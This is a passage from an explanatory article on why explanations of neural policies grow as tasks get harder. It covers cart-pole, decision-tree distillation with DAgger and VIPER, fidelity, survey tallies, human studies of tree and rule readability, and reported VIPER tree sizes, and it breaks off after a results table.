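# Why explanations of neural policies become unwieldy as models grow: the limits of text, trees and graphs

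## What is a neural policy, and what does explaining one involve?

A neural policy is a neural network that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. It can be a small controller that balances a pole or steers a simulated robot, or a language model that writes text or operates software. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, until the actions work well, but it doesn't produce a readable explanation of why they work. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to supply one, often as text, a decision tree or a graph. These explanations can be very short for small problems but tend to grow for larger ones. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) describes the simpler models that commonly stand in for a policy as "known to grow to large sizes, lowering interpretability".

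### Agents, states and returns

The vocabulary of policies comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Cart-pole, a test problem from the 1980s, illustrates the main terms. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart on a track, and the agent must keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. The details here come from Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the documentation for a standard software version. At each time step the agent receives the state, the information on which it bases its action. In cart-pole the state is four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle and angular velocity), so its dimension is four. The action is one of the two pushes. Every step earns a reward of 1, and the episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed. The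 return is the total reward in the episode, so a perfect controller scores 500.

A policy is the rule that turns states into actions. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe the goal of learning as the policy with the highest expected return, usually with later rewards discounted. The policy could be a table if each of the four variables took only a few values. Because they vary continuously, a network replaces the table. It takes the four numbers as input, computes weighted sums of them in a middle layer of simple units, and scores the two pushes in an output layer. With 64 units in the middle layer, such a network has 450 parameters, and a person who read them all would learn almost nothing about balancing poles.

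A language model fits the same definition, as Han and Hu (2026) show in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens (words or pieces of words) generated so far, the action is the next token, and taking the action appends that token to the state. The reward arrives once, with the last token of the response. In a conversation, part of the state comes from outside the model. In one task from *LMRL Gym* (2023), a set of benchmarks for language models that act over several turns, the policy writes a car seller's lines, the environment supplies the buyer's, and the whole exchange forms the state. For models that operate software, researchers may count a larger unit as the action. *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024) treats a whole phrase as one action, which the system then converts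 into a command. Explaining why a model chose a command is different from explaining why it chose a single token, and one command may contain dozens of tokens.

### One rule in three forms

Suppose a cart-pole network has learned to push the cart in whichever direction the pole is tipping. We can write this rule as a sentence: "If the pole is tipping to the right, push right; otherwise push left." The sentence uses one predicate, a yes-or-no statement about the state, which we can check here from the sign of the pole's angular velocity.

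As a decision tree, the rule has three nodes:

```
Is the pole tipping to the right?
   ├── yes: push right
   └── no:  push left
```

The question is an internal node and the two actions are leaves. Bigger trees work the same way. *MAVIPER* (2022), a method for training tree policies for several agents at once, uses trees in which each internal node compares one feature of the state with a cutoff value and each leaf holds an action.

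As a graph, the rule can have one node for each situation and an arrow for what the agent does there and where that leads, usually after several pushes:

```
tipping right  ── push right ──>  tipping left
tipping left   ── push left  ──>  tipping right
```

These arrows form a loop. A graph with one-way arrows and no loops is called a directed acyclic graph (DAG). A decision tree is a DAG whose branches never rejoin.

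At this size, anyone can read the sentence, and a programmer can run the tree as it stands. The graph shows the back-and-forth rhythm of balancing, which the sentence and the tree don't show. All three are also short enough for a reader to notice that the rule leaves out the cart's position, so nothing in it stops the cart from drifting off the end of the track.

Real policies are sometimes this simple. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained a small network to keep the pole up while moving the cart to the right, then extracted decision trees from it. A tree with one question and two leaves earned the full return, which was 200 in their version. Under a linear approximation of the physics, an automatic solver proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole would stay up for the first ten steps. On harder tasks, the same method produced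 trees with hundreds or thousands of nodes.

### Surrogates, distillation and fidelity

The extracted tree is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates a policy and that people read in its place. Distillation means training a surrogate on the actions that the original policy chooses. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The network first plays some episodes, and the experimenter records each state together with the network's action. A standard algorithm then fits a tree to those records. The tree makes mistakes that lead it into states the network never visited. So in the next round the tree plays, the network supplies the action it would have taken in each state, and the algorithm fits another tree to the enlarged collection. This repeats for a set number of rounds. VIPER,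 the method of Bastani and colleagues, also gives extra weight to states in which a wrong action would greatly reduce the return.

Fidelity measures how often the surrogate and the policy agree. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) gives the formula

$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}\{\pi_{\text{surrogate}}(s) = \pi_{\text{original}}(s)\},$$

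where S is a set of states and the term inside the sum is 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they differ. Action agreement remains the measure in recent work such as *ReShap* (2026). A fidelity of 0.95 means a different action in one state out of twenty, and the figure depends on which states the experimenter collects.

Fidelity can also mislead about return. Bastani and colleagues construct a corridor in which the expert walks left and, at one spot, turns down to collect a large reward. A copy that always walks left disagrees with the expert at only that step but collects nothing. Another copy, which always walks right, disagrees almost everywhere but reaches a different exit and collects nearly the expert's reward. The first copy therefore has much higher fidelity, even though the second performs far better. Anyone comparing surrogates needs to measure both fidelity and return. Even when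 both are excellent, Milani and colleagues point out that the reader is still looking at an approximation, which may act differently from the original policy in situations that the training examples never covered.

A surrogate for the whole policy is a global explanation. A local explanation covers one decision, such as why the controller just pushed left. Local explanations can avoid the fidelity problem. *STACHE* (2025), a method for environments with discrete states, uses an exact search instead of an approximate copy, so its explanations match the policy completely. However, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) warn in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* that local explanations don't show whether the same logic holds for a nearby input, and that readers may wrongly assume it does. Explaining every decision in one cart-pole episode could also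 take 500 local explanations.

### Following one decision and reading the whole model

Short explanations are useful because a person can work through them. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls this property simulatability, meaning that a person given the input and the model could calculate the output step by step in a reasonable time. Lipton also distinguishes the effort of following one decision from that of reading the whole model, because a tree's total size can grow much faster than the length of the path from its root to a leaf.

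If every path through a decision tree has 20 questions, a reader can follow one decision in a few minutes. But the complete tree has 2^20, or 1,048,576, leaves and 1,048,575 questions. Nobody will read all of it to check whether the cart goes the wrong way in some state. Lipton concludes that trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a deep one may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

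Any claim about explanation size therefore needs a unit, such as nodes, leaves, edges, conditions or words. Wu and colleagues use average path length, the number of tests a tree applies to a typical input. They prefer it to a count of all nodes because the total penalises trees that are quick for most inputs and complicated for a few outliers. Average path length suits a doctor who checks one prediction at a time, but it suits a safety inspector much less well, because the inspector may be looking for those outliers.

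Kohler and colleagues measure both kinds of effort by machine. They rewrite every surrogate as plain step-by-step Python, then time a single decision and record the program's size in bytes. Trees take less time per decision than neural networks, but a network's program can be smaller than that of a tree with a similar number of parameters, which is broadly consistent with Lipton's argument. Time and program size are proxies for human effort, which can only be measured through experiments with readers.

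### What grows when a model grows

A "larger" policy can have more parameters, more state variables, or longer and more varied behaviour. A language model is larger than a cart-pole controller in all three ways, so comparing the two cannot show which difference made the explanation longer.

Parameter count is the least reliable guide. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015) showed in *Net2Net* how to enlarge a network without changing what it computes. To widen a layer, they duplicate a unit along with its incoming weights and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, so that together the copies contribute what the single unit did before. To deepen the network, they insert a layer that passes its input through unchanged, which works for several common types of unit. If we enlarged the invented cart-pole network this way to a billion parameters, it would still push in the direction the pole is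 tipping, and the three-node tree would still describe it perfectly.

When the state has more variables, a rule may have to refer to more things. Cart-pole has 4 state variables. For versions of Atari games that supply object positions instead of raw pixels, Kohler and colleagues list 20 for Pong and 180 for Seaquest, a submarine game that none of their surrogates solved. They also fitted a statistical model to see which attributes of a task best predict how simulatable its surrogates are. State dimension accounted for 81 percent of the predictive weight for time per decision and 36 percent for program size, the largest share in both cases. This is a correlation across sixteen environments, and the ones with many variables also differ in other ways (Seaquest has 18 actions, cart-pole 2). Extra variables also don't always make an explanation larger. A cart-pole agent that also receives the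 room temperature has five state variables but needs no bigger tree. Language models have far more possible states. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens.

Behaviour can go on for longer without becoming harder to describe. The older version of cart-pole in Gymnasium stops at 200 steps and the newer one at 500, but a rule that keeps the pole up indefinitely works for both. In the analysis by Kohler and colleagues, the length of the expert's episodes carried only about a tenth of the predictive weight. More varied behaviour does need a longer description. If the cart also had to stop at stations and reverse when a light changed, the rule would need further conditions for each.

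A surrogate's size depends on the network's whole mapping from states to actions and on how closely the surrogate must match it. Wu and colleagues showed this by training networks with the same architecture and number of parameters, using a penalty that favours functions short trees can imitate. On a synthetic task, a weak penalty led to a large tree that was hard to interpret, while a strong penalty led to a tree with three conditions that matched the rule used to generate the data.

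*Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) proves a related result for networks that implicitly compute a decision tree. If simple weighted sums of the network's internal values give the tree's intermediate steps, and inputs are drawn uniformly from strings of bits, an efficient algorithm can recover an explicit tree of the same size. The number of neurons affects the bound on the algorithm's running time but not the size of the tree.

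Network size may still matter indirectly, because a larger network can compute more intricate functions. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied policies that divide the state space into regions in which the action is a linear function of the state. They trained 18 network shapes, with 32 to 192 neurons, on four simulated movement tasks. The density of regions along the agent's path rose roughly in proportion to the number of neurons, although all the networks were large enough to achieve near state-of-the-art returns. An explanation that described each region separately would therefore grow with the network. A surrogate that is allowed some error could be smaller if the policy has many neighbouring regions with almost the same action, because it could merge them. But networks also learn some functions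 that no small tree can represent, as Boix-Adserà notes, and a better distillation algorithm will not produce a small, accurate tree for those.

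## How do we know that explanation methods were tested mostly on small problems?

Some policies provably have no small, accurate tree, but we can't tell from this how often researchers run into the problem. They can do so only if they try their methods on large policies, which they seldom did in the early years of explainable reinforcement learning. The evidence comes from literature reviews, which record what each published study tested. Wells and Bednarz (2021) raised this complaint early on, in *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*.

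### What Wells and Bednarz counted

They searched four digital libraries for papers that paired "reinforcement learning" with terms such as "explainable" or "black box". The search returned 520 results, or 404 without duplicates. They narrowed these to 69 by reading titles and abstracts, then to 20 by reading the full papers, because many only mentioned reinforcement learning in passing or used it to explain some other kind of system. They found five more by following citations. All 25 papers date from 2017 to 2019.

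Sixteen of the 25 papers used video games, five used a grid-world (a board of squares that the agent moves around), four used robotics and two used autonomous vehicles. Some papers fall into more than one group. Only six tried their method on more than one example, and each of those stayed within a single domain, for example by using several games. Seventeen did not test their method with users.

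Besides these counts, Wells and Bednarz made a judgement that all the papers presented effectively "toy" examples or deliberately narrowed case studies. They set no size below which a problem is a toy, and one of the 25 papers proposes a conceptual framework without implementing it, so it had no experiment to classify. The label also mixes up size and realism. Their examples include both a cart-pole study and a study of StarCraft II, a strategy game that is hard for AI systems but isn't a practical application. Only size matters for how explanations grow, and a video game can easily be a larger problem than an industrial controller.

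Many of the researchers admitted that their own methods would be hard to extend to more complex domains, though Wells and Bednarz don't say how many. Tabrez and Hayes, for instance, built an agent that warns people about bad moves in a Sudoku-style game and tells them which rule they would break, but acknowledged that the approach does not scale. Only Sridharan and Meadows presented scalability as a strength of their system, which explains a robot's behavior. They had evaluated it on moving objects to a target location and following a recipe, so their claim that it would scale was a prediction, as were the other researchers' doubts about their own methods.

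### Why the number of states explodes

Wells and Bednarz put most of the narrowing down to combinatorial explosion: as states and actions multiply, so do the combinations that a method may have to consider. Suppose a delivery robot moves around a 5-by-5 grid. It has 25 possible positions, and it is either carrying a parcel or not, which makes 50 states. If the building has *d* doors, each open or shut, the number of states is

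$$25 \times 2 \times 2^{d}.$$

Five doors give 1,600 states and twenty give 52,428,800. If the robot has five actions, a method that checks every action in every state must check 262,144,000 cases with twenty doors.

Continuous variables cause the same problem when a method divides them into ranges. With ten ranges per variable, cart-pole's four variables produce 10,000 cells. The 20-variable version of Pong produces 10^20, and the 180-variable version of Seaquest produces 10^180.

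The explosion is the biggest problem for methods that have to cover the whole state space. Verily, one system in the review, considers all possible states to check whether a network that manages tasks such as video streaming can ever violate a stated requirement. If it can, Verily produces a counterexample. Queries took more than 40 seconds in its authors' tests, and Wells and Bednarz note that nobody had yet tested how it scales. Hayes and Shah, who generate textual summaries, recommended restricting the states and actions for the same reason.

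However, extra variables don't have to make the explanation longer, as with the cart-pole agent that also receives the room temperature. The explosion is why some methods come to need a lot of computation, but it doesn't determine how long their explanations must be.

Human labour is another obstacle. Ehsan and colleagues trained a network to produce explanations for an agent playing Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road. Their training data came from people who played the game and explained each move aloud. Wells and Bednarz point out that this would be arduous in a larger game. A faster computer would not help much, because people would still have to play the game and explain their moves.

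### What changed in later reviews

The 25 papers are at least seven years old, and later reviews cover more work. Milani and colleagues discussed a representative sample of 49 papers from 92 candidates. Bekkemoen's *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (2023) covered 189 studies, nearly all from 2017 to mid-2022. Saulières's *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning: Targets, Methods and Needs* (2026) covered more than 250 papers up to 2024, of which 238 fall directly within the field.

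Milani and colleagues found that test domains ranged from toy control problems to games and real healthcare data, but they didn't tally them. Bekkemoen provides much better evidence in an appendix that lists each study's test environments. Of the 34 distillation studies, nine used cart-pole, and about half used road driving, traffic lights, ship docking, healthcare data or power grids. Other studies in the appendix cover blood-glucose control, investment portfolios and the tilt of radio antennas. The complaint that researchers rarely test outside video games is therefore out of date.

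It is harder to tell whether the problems also became larger, because the appendix names the environments but doesn't give the number of state variables, the size of the network or the size of the explanation. A practical domain can still be a small problem. One of the driving tasks is following the car in front, which a controller can do using its own speed, the gap and the other car's speed. By comparison, an agent that plays Atari from the screen receives thousands of pixel values.

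Bekkemoen thought in 2023 that many studies still used toy environments or games, even where the method might suit other tasks, but he doesn't say how many. Like Lipton, he also warns about very deep trees. Milani and colleagues have a similar worry about summaries made of selected clips of an agent's behaviour. They argue that in a complex environment, the clips may be so far apart in time that the viewer can't make sense of them. Both warnings are plausible, but they are the reviewers' opinions, and they didn't measure how deep a tree or how complex an environment must be before these problems appear.

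Saulières ends by listing four things the field needs: comparisons between methods, better metrics, user studies and user interfaces. Scalability isn't on the list, but it may still be unsolved. Researchers rarely collect the evidence that would settle the question. Saulières reports that only 55 of the 238 papers compare their explanations with those of another method from the field. Unless researchers run different methods on the same tasks, they cannot find out whose explanations grow fastest.

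Tests with users are about as rare, and the larger reviews give no sign that they have become more common:

| Review | Latest papers covered | Papers counted | Papers with a user test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells and Bednarz | 2019 | 25 | 8 (32%) |
| Milani and colleagues | 2021 | 49 | 12 (24%) |
| Bekkemoen | 2022 | 189 | about 40 (just over 20%) |
| Saulières | 2024 | 238 | 55 (23%) |

The reviewers used different selection rules, so the fall from 32 percent may not reflect a real change. The low percentage matters more than the fall, because roughly three in four studies had no readers who could have reported that an explanation became unreadable on a larger task.

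The four reviews in the table also overlap heavily, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent surveys of separate work would be. Saulières built his collection partly from twelve earlier surveys, including those by Wells and Bednarz, Milani and colleagues, and Glanois and colleagues. All four reviews include a 2018 method by Verma and colleagues that turns a policy for a racing game into a readable program.

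### What a lack of large tests can show

Reviews are good evidence of what researchers tried and what limits they admit to, but weak evidence that a method would fail on a larger problem. Cart-pole is popular partly because a student can train a controller on a laptop and repeat the experiment many times. Milani and colleagues also want benchmarks for tree policies to include simple environments such as cart-pole, where a decision tree can represent the best possible policy and researchers can check whether a method finds it. Researchers may therefore choose cart-pole without having tried a larger problem and failed.

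The published record could also make scaling look easier than it is. A team that gets a readable tree on cart-pole and an enormous one on a harder task may write up only the first. Reviewers can't count unpublished experiments, so we don't know how common this is.

The 2021 review by Wells and Bednarz is also limited in coverage. In it, "all papers" means a fairly small sample of 25, which doesn't include VIPER, the tree-extraction method that Bastani and colleagues published in 2018. They tested VIPER on Pong and a simulated running robot as well as cart-pole. Their results are also more informative about growth than any of the tallies, because they ran one method on tasks of different difficulty and reported how large the trees became.

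In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2021 survey of ten open challenges, the reviewers wrote that they knew of no general, well-performing interpretable method for deep reinforcement learning that made an agent's actions or intent transparent. This is useful testimony about what specialists had seen by 2021, but it isn't a measurement and doesn't cover later methods.

### Reviews of language-model interpretability

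Researchers who study language models, by contrast, often work on large networks but explain only parts of them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, review mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal computations. They report that by mid-2024 researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters. Features are internal patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts.

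Even so, Barez and colleagues conclude that current methods usually scale poorly with model size. Methods that take little computing power tend to give only a coarse picture. One example is probes, which test whether a network's internal values contain a given piece of information. Tracing a computation in detail can take more computing power than is practical for the largest models. Barez and colleagues' main example is the cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the original model's computations using parts that are easier to interpret. Training one for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip), and they call extending the method to frontier models intractable.

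The cost figure doesn't show by itself that the method is intractable. If a chip rents for a few dollars an hour, a few thousand GPU-hours cost roughly ten thousand dollars, which a company that trains frontier models can afford. To show that the method is intractable, we would need to know how the cost rises between 9 billion parameters and the largest models, and how much of the model's behaviour the result explains. We also can't infer from the cost of training a transcoder how long or readable the resulting explanation will be.

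Barez and colleagues don't tally the sizes of the models that researchers have tested, so they give no figure comparable to the 16 video-game papers out of 25. They do give a good reason not to treat small problems as solved. It took three attempts to explain how networks trained on group operations, a single, well-defined task in abstract arithmetic, compute their answers. Chughtai and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, a third team showed that both explanations were incomplete and offered a broader one that included them.

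## How large an explanation can people use?

About three in four studies in explainable reinforcement learning did not test their explanations on people, so most of what we know about readable size comes from experiments with classifiers, models that sort cases into categories. A classification tree has the same form as a policy tree, except that its leaves hold categories such as "mammal" or "fish" instead of actions. The experimenters gave people trees or written rules of different sizes, asked questions about them, and recorded how quickly and accurately people answered. Larger explanations usually slowed people down, but the effect on accuracy is less clear.

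### Classification trees

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, tested 69 students, data-mining researchers and other IT specialists on trees that sorted animals into seven classes using familiar facts, such as whether an animal has feathers or gives milk. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves, or 4 to 20 nodes in all.

People did best at classifying an animal, answering 97.6 percent of these questions correctly. They scored 96 percent when checking whether a tree agreed with a statement about animals, and 87.7 percent when working out which facts would have to change for an animal to be classified differently. They did worst at searching a tree for an unusual property, such as a bird not flying, where they scored 72.8 percent.

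The depth of the leaf people had to reach slowed them most. In the classification task, a deeper leaf significantly increased the answer time in 13 of 18 comparisons between otherwise similar questions, and the rated difficulty in 16 of 18. Depth didn't affect accuracy. Extra leaves elsewhere in the tree also slowed people, but only on nontrivial questions. The larger effect of depth fits Lipton's distinction between following one decision and reading a whole model, because someone who classifies an animal can ignore every branch except one. The number of leaves mattered more in the search for unusual properties, where people had to scan most of the tree.

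Larger models seem to have caused people more difficulty in an earlier experiment. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared trees and rules with decision tables, which list combinations of conditions and the outcome of each. Business students who had never used any of these formats classified cases, checked statements and judged whether two models were equivalent. According to the summary in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2014), the students did best with tables, and larger models made them slower, less accurate and less confident. Their inexperience may explain why accuracy fell more than it did with the animal trees, but the two experiments also differed in subject matter and tasks.

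### Rule sets and price models

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured separately how much harder each kind of complexity made an explanation to use. They used rule sets, which are lists of independent if-then lines, about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens. For example, a line might specify that an alien who is calm on a sunny day wants spices or grains. Because the aliens were invented, nobody could answer from prior knowledge.

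Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take unusually long over an answer. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether changing one fact about the alien would change the verdict. In the experiment on length, the rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines. In other experiments, the researchers varied the number of new concepts from one to five, and the number of times the relevant conditions appeared from two to five. A new concept is a combination of conditions that the reader has to work out before applying the rule.

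The table gives their estimates of the extra time per question, counting only correct answers:

| Change to the rule set | Recipes | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each line's recommendation | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| One more appearance of the relevant conditions | 0.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

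New concepts increased response time by a statistically significant amount for both subjects, longer rule sets did so for only one, and repetition did so for neither. Going from 2 lines to 10 added only eight or nine seconds. None of the changes had a significant effect on accuracy, probably because people were told to put accuracy ahead of speed and could take longer over the harder questions. In pilot trials with a time limit, accuracy was much lower.

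Lage and colleagues also found that shorter lines don't always help. When they named a concept, defined it on a separate line and then used the name in the rules, people took 8 to 13 seconds longer than when the rules spelled out the conditions in full. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that the separate definitions made the rules harder to scan, and that highlighting might solve the problem, but they didn't test this. The result matters for policies because naming recurring combinations of conditions is an obvious way to shorten a long explanation.

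These times probably underestimate the difficulty for the general public, because the researchers excluded anyone who couldn't answer the practice questions. Many of those people were rushing to collect their payment, but some may have found even the small rule sets confusing.

People make more mistakes with longer models on some tasks. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) asked people to work out what price a model would predict for an apartment, using either two features or eight. Lage and colleagues report that people were less accurate with the eight-feature model. The two models' predictions were within about 8 percent of each other for 13 of the 14 test apartments, so the difficulty came mainly from the longer model's length and not from stranger predictions.

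### Reading an explanation while working with an agent

In all these experiments, people could give the explanation their full attention, but someone working alongside an agent has to read and act at the same time. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) studied this in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, using Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things. Their AI teammate's policy consisted of two decision trees. One inferred what the human was doing, and the other used that inference to choose the teammate's action. Each tree had four leaves, and therefore seven nodes if every question had two answers.

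In the first experiment, 48 people watched the game and answered quizzes about it every two minutes. They saw either no explanation, a short phrase giving the policy's current output, or the trees with the active path highlighted. Both explanations helped people understand how the teammate made decisions, but only the trees made them significantly better at predicting what it would do next.

In the second experiment, Paleja and colleagues timed 30 people as they built a house of 89 objects with the teammate. All of them had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours, and they were divided into 13 novices and 17 experts by how quickly they had built the house alone. The novices finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation. The trees did not make them significantly faster than no explanation, and they were slower with the trees than with the phrase. The experts were slower with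 explanations than without, and also slower when the display covered both parts of the policy instead of only the part that chose the action.

Paleja and colleagues suspect that the Minecraft experts could already anticipate a cooperative teammate, so the explanation only distracted them. In the animal study, the experts were data-mining researchers, and their expertise made them faster and more accurate because the task was to read trees. Whether experts need a shorter explanation therefore depends on what they are experts in.

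The experiment shows that a few nodes can be too many for a busy person, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size. Paleja and colleagues didn't vary the depth of the trees, as they acknowledge, and a phrase differs from a tree in format as well as length. The comparison between one part of the policy and both is closer to a test of size, but it showed a difference only among the experts. The groups were small, and the researchers chose the dividing line between novices and experts after seeing how fast people built.

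People liked the trees even when the trees didn't help them. Participants rated the teammate that displayed its trees as more intelligent than the one that gave no explanation, and felt closer to it. Based on these ratings alone, the trees would have seemed worth showing to everyone. Yet Dorsch and Moll (2025) reviewed work on explainable reinforcement learning from 2017 to 2025 and found that researchers rarely measure whether explanations improve people's decisions.

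Explanations that are easy to understand can also mislead. In an online study of 200 people, Xuan, Small and colleagues examined whether readers know what an explanation covers and what it leaves out. People were more likely to misinterpret the explanations that were easy to understand. Those explanations weren't about policies, but people could misinterpret a short summary of a policy in the same way. Someone who reads that a controller pushes the cart in the direction the pole is tipping may assume that it also keeps the cart on the track.

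### Is there a maximum readable size?

None of these experiments supports a numerical cut-off, because none kept enlarging an explanation until people could no longer use it. Piltaver and colleagues kept their trees small so that the text would stay legible, and argued that people rarely use large trees in practice. On average, their respondents didn't rate any of the trees as difficult to comprehend. The researchers warn against applying the results to much larger trees.

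A policy tree with 1,000 nodes, which is within the range that Bastani and colleagues extracted on harder tasks, is 50 times the size of the largest animal tree. The longest rule set had only 10 lines, and each line added about a second per question. At that rate, 1,000 lines would take about 17 minutes per question, but the rate may not hold for much longer rule sets. Readers might learn to skip to the relevant lines, or they might lose their place and give up.

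George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory, and Lage and colleagues mention this as a reason to expect some limit on explanations. That doesn't mean the limit is seven nodes or lines, because readers can look back at the page and a single item can contain a lot of information. The letters CIAFBINSA are nine items to most people who don't see a pattern in them, but three to someone who recognises CIA, FBI and NSA. Participants also coped with ten-line rule sets without a significant loss of accuracy.

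A limit would also depend on whether the reader is checking one decision or the whole policy, how much time they have and how many mistakes are acceptable. Experiments covering all these combinations would be hard to run. Kohler and colleagues argue for scoring policies with computed proxies, such as inference time and program size, because studies with people take time, need a variety of participants and must meet ethical requirements.

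### Does size measure the wrong thing?

The computer scientist Alex Freitas considers size, such as the number of nodes in a tree, an over-simplistic measure of comprehensibility. Piltaver and colleagues cite this view in support of their survey. A large tree with questions about feathers and fins may be easier to follow than a small one with questions about variables called x7 and x12.

In a survey, Piltaver and colleagues showed people pairs of trees and asked which was more comprehensible, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 3 (one was much more comprehensible). People rated a tree with 4 leaves an average of 1.92 points more comprehensible than one with 10. Meaningful names had an advantage of 1.54 points over meaningless ones on trees of the same size, so losing the names lowered the rating almost as much as adding six leaves. A graphical display had an advantage of 2.31 points over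 plain text, which was larger than either of these differences. These ratings are opinions based on one question per comparison, and the survey didn't test whether names or graphics also made people faster.

The rule-set experiments do provide times, which support the same conclusion. A new concept added about as much time as five or six extra lines. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, a paper on the same experiments, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) conclude that new concepts increase the difficulty of simulating a model more than extra length does, and that extra length matters more than repetition. An algorithm that removes three lines from an explanation by introducing one unfamiliar concept could therefore make it slower to read.

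There is also some evidence that larger explanations can be better. According to Lage and colleagues, Kulesza and colleagues found that people needed fairly complete explanations to form an accurate picture of how a recommendation system worked. A study by Allahyari and Lavesson, in which 50 students compared pairs of classifiers, is harder to interpret. Lage and colleagues cite it as evidence that larger models can be more interpretable, but Piltaver and colleagues cite it for a negative correlation between complexity and understandability. In their 2014 paper, Piltaver and colleagues suggest that the students may have disliked some of the simple trees because these contradicted what they already knew. If so, the study is better evidence about the trees' content than about their size.

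However, size predicts difficulty well when the other factors stay the same. Across 11 animal trees with the same display and the same kind of attributes, leaf count had a correlation of 0.97 with people's average ratings of difficulty, compared with 0.88 for total node count and only 0.57 for depth. Leaf count is thus a reasonable way to compare two small trees for the same policy that use the same state variables, though it is a poor way to compare a tree that tests the angle of a pole with one that tests the brightness of individual pixels, or a tree with a paragraph of text.

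None of these experiments compared a large tree with familiar attributes to a small one with obscure attributes, so Freitas's objection is plausible but only indirectly tested. Even if it is correct, it may not help much with the trees that researchers extract from difficult policies. The animal trees had familiar attributes, a clear layout and at most 11 leaves, yet data-mining experts missed 11 percent of the unusual properties hidden in them. Students, who had all taken at least an introductory data-mining course, missed 36 percent. A safety inspector searching a policy tree for rare mistakes has a similar task, with perhaps a hundred times as many leaves to check.

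## How large are decision trees that copy neural policies?

The smallest tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted with VIPER, their 2018 method, has 3 nodes, and the largest has 9,757. The difference depends partly on the task and partly on how the experimenter collects the training data, how close the tree's return must be to the network's, and when the fitting algorithm stops adding splits.

### How VIPER builds a tree

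The usual distillation loop is DAgger, a method for training a student to imitate an expert. The tree plays, the network labels the states the tree reaches, and a fitting algorithm builds the next tree from all the states labeled so far. VIPER, a later method, adds a step before each fitting, in which it samples a training set from these states, picking some more often than others. CART, a standard tree-fitting algorithm, then finds the question that best separates the recorded actions, splits the states accordingly, and repeats the search within each part. VIPER keeps the best tree from all the rounds. For the Atari game Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of 10 episodes each.

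Plain DAgger treats every wrong action as equally bad. VIPER instead draws each state with a probability proportional to

$$\tilde{\ell}(s) = V(s) - \min_{a} Q(s,a).$$

V(s) is the expected return from state s if the network follows its own policy. Q(s,a) is the expected return if it takes action a once and then follows its policy. V(s) minus the lowest Q(s,a) is how much expected return the network would lose by taking the worst available action.

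Suppose a cart-pole episode has 300 steps left. When the pole is nearly upright, a wrong push is easy to correct, so the worst action might still leave an expected return of 299, and the weight is 300 − 299 = 1. If the pole is close to the 12-degree limit, a wrong push might end the episode after 5 more steps, for a weight of 300 − 5 = 295. If both states are equally common in the collection, VIPER will draw the dangerous one 295 times as often.

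VIPER's tree can be much smaller than DAgger's. In many states the controller's action hardly matters, but the network's choices there may still follow an intricate pattern. DAgger's tree needs extra splits to reproduce that pattern. VIPER's training set contains few of those states, so its tree can omit those splits, though its actions there may then differ from the network's.

Some networks output only the probability of each action, not an estimate of return. For these, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability in place of Q. The weight then depends on how low a probability the network assigns to its least likely action, which is only a proxy for how much return that action would lose.

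Bastani and colleagues also proved a guarantee for the weighting. In the worst case, the return that a DAgger student loses can grow with the square of the episode's length, because one mistake may lose all the return that would have followed. With the weighting, the loss grows only in proportion to the length, as long as the student is accurate in the critical states. But the proof assumes a convex measure of error, which decision trees don't have, so the evidence for using VIPER with trees is experimental.

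### The sizes VIPER produced

These are the sizes that Bastani and colleagues report, counting both questions and leaves:

| Task | State variables | Method | Nodes | Tree's return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, moving right | 4 | VIPER | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong | 5 | VIPER | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 7 | VIPER | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Atari Pong | 7 | DAgger | 7,967 | 21 | 21 |
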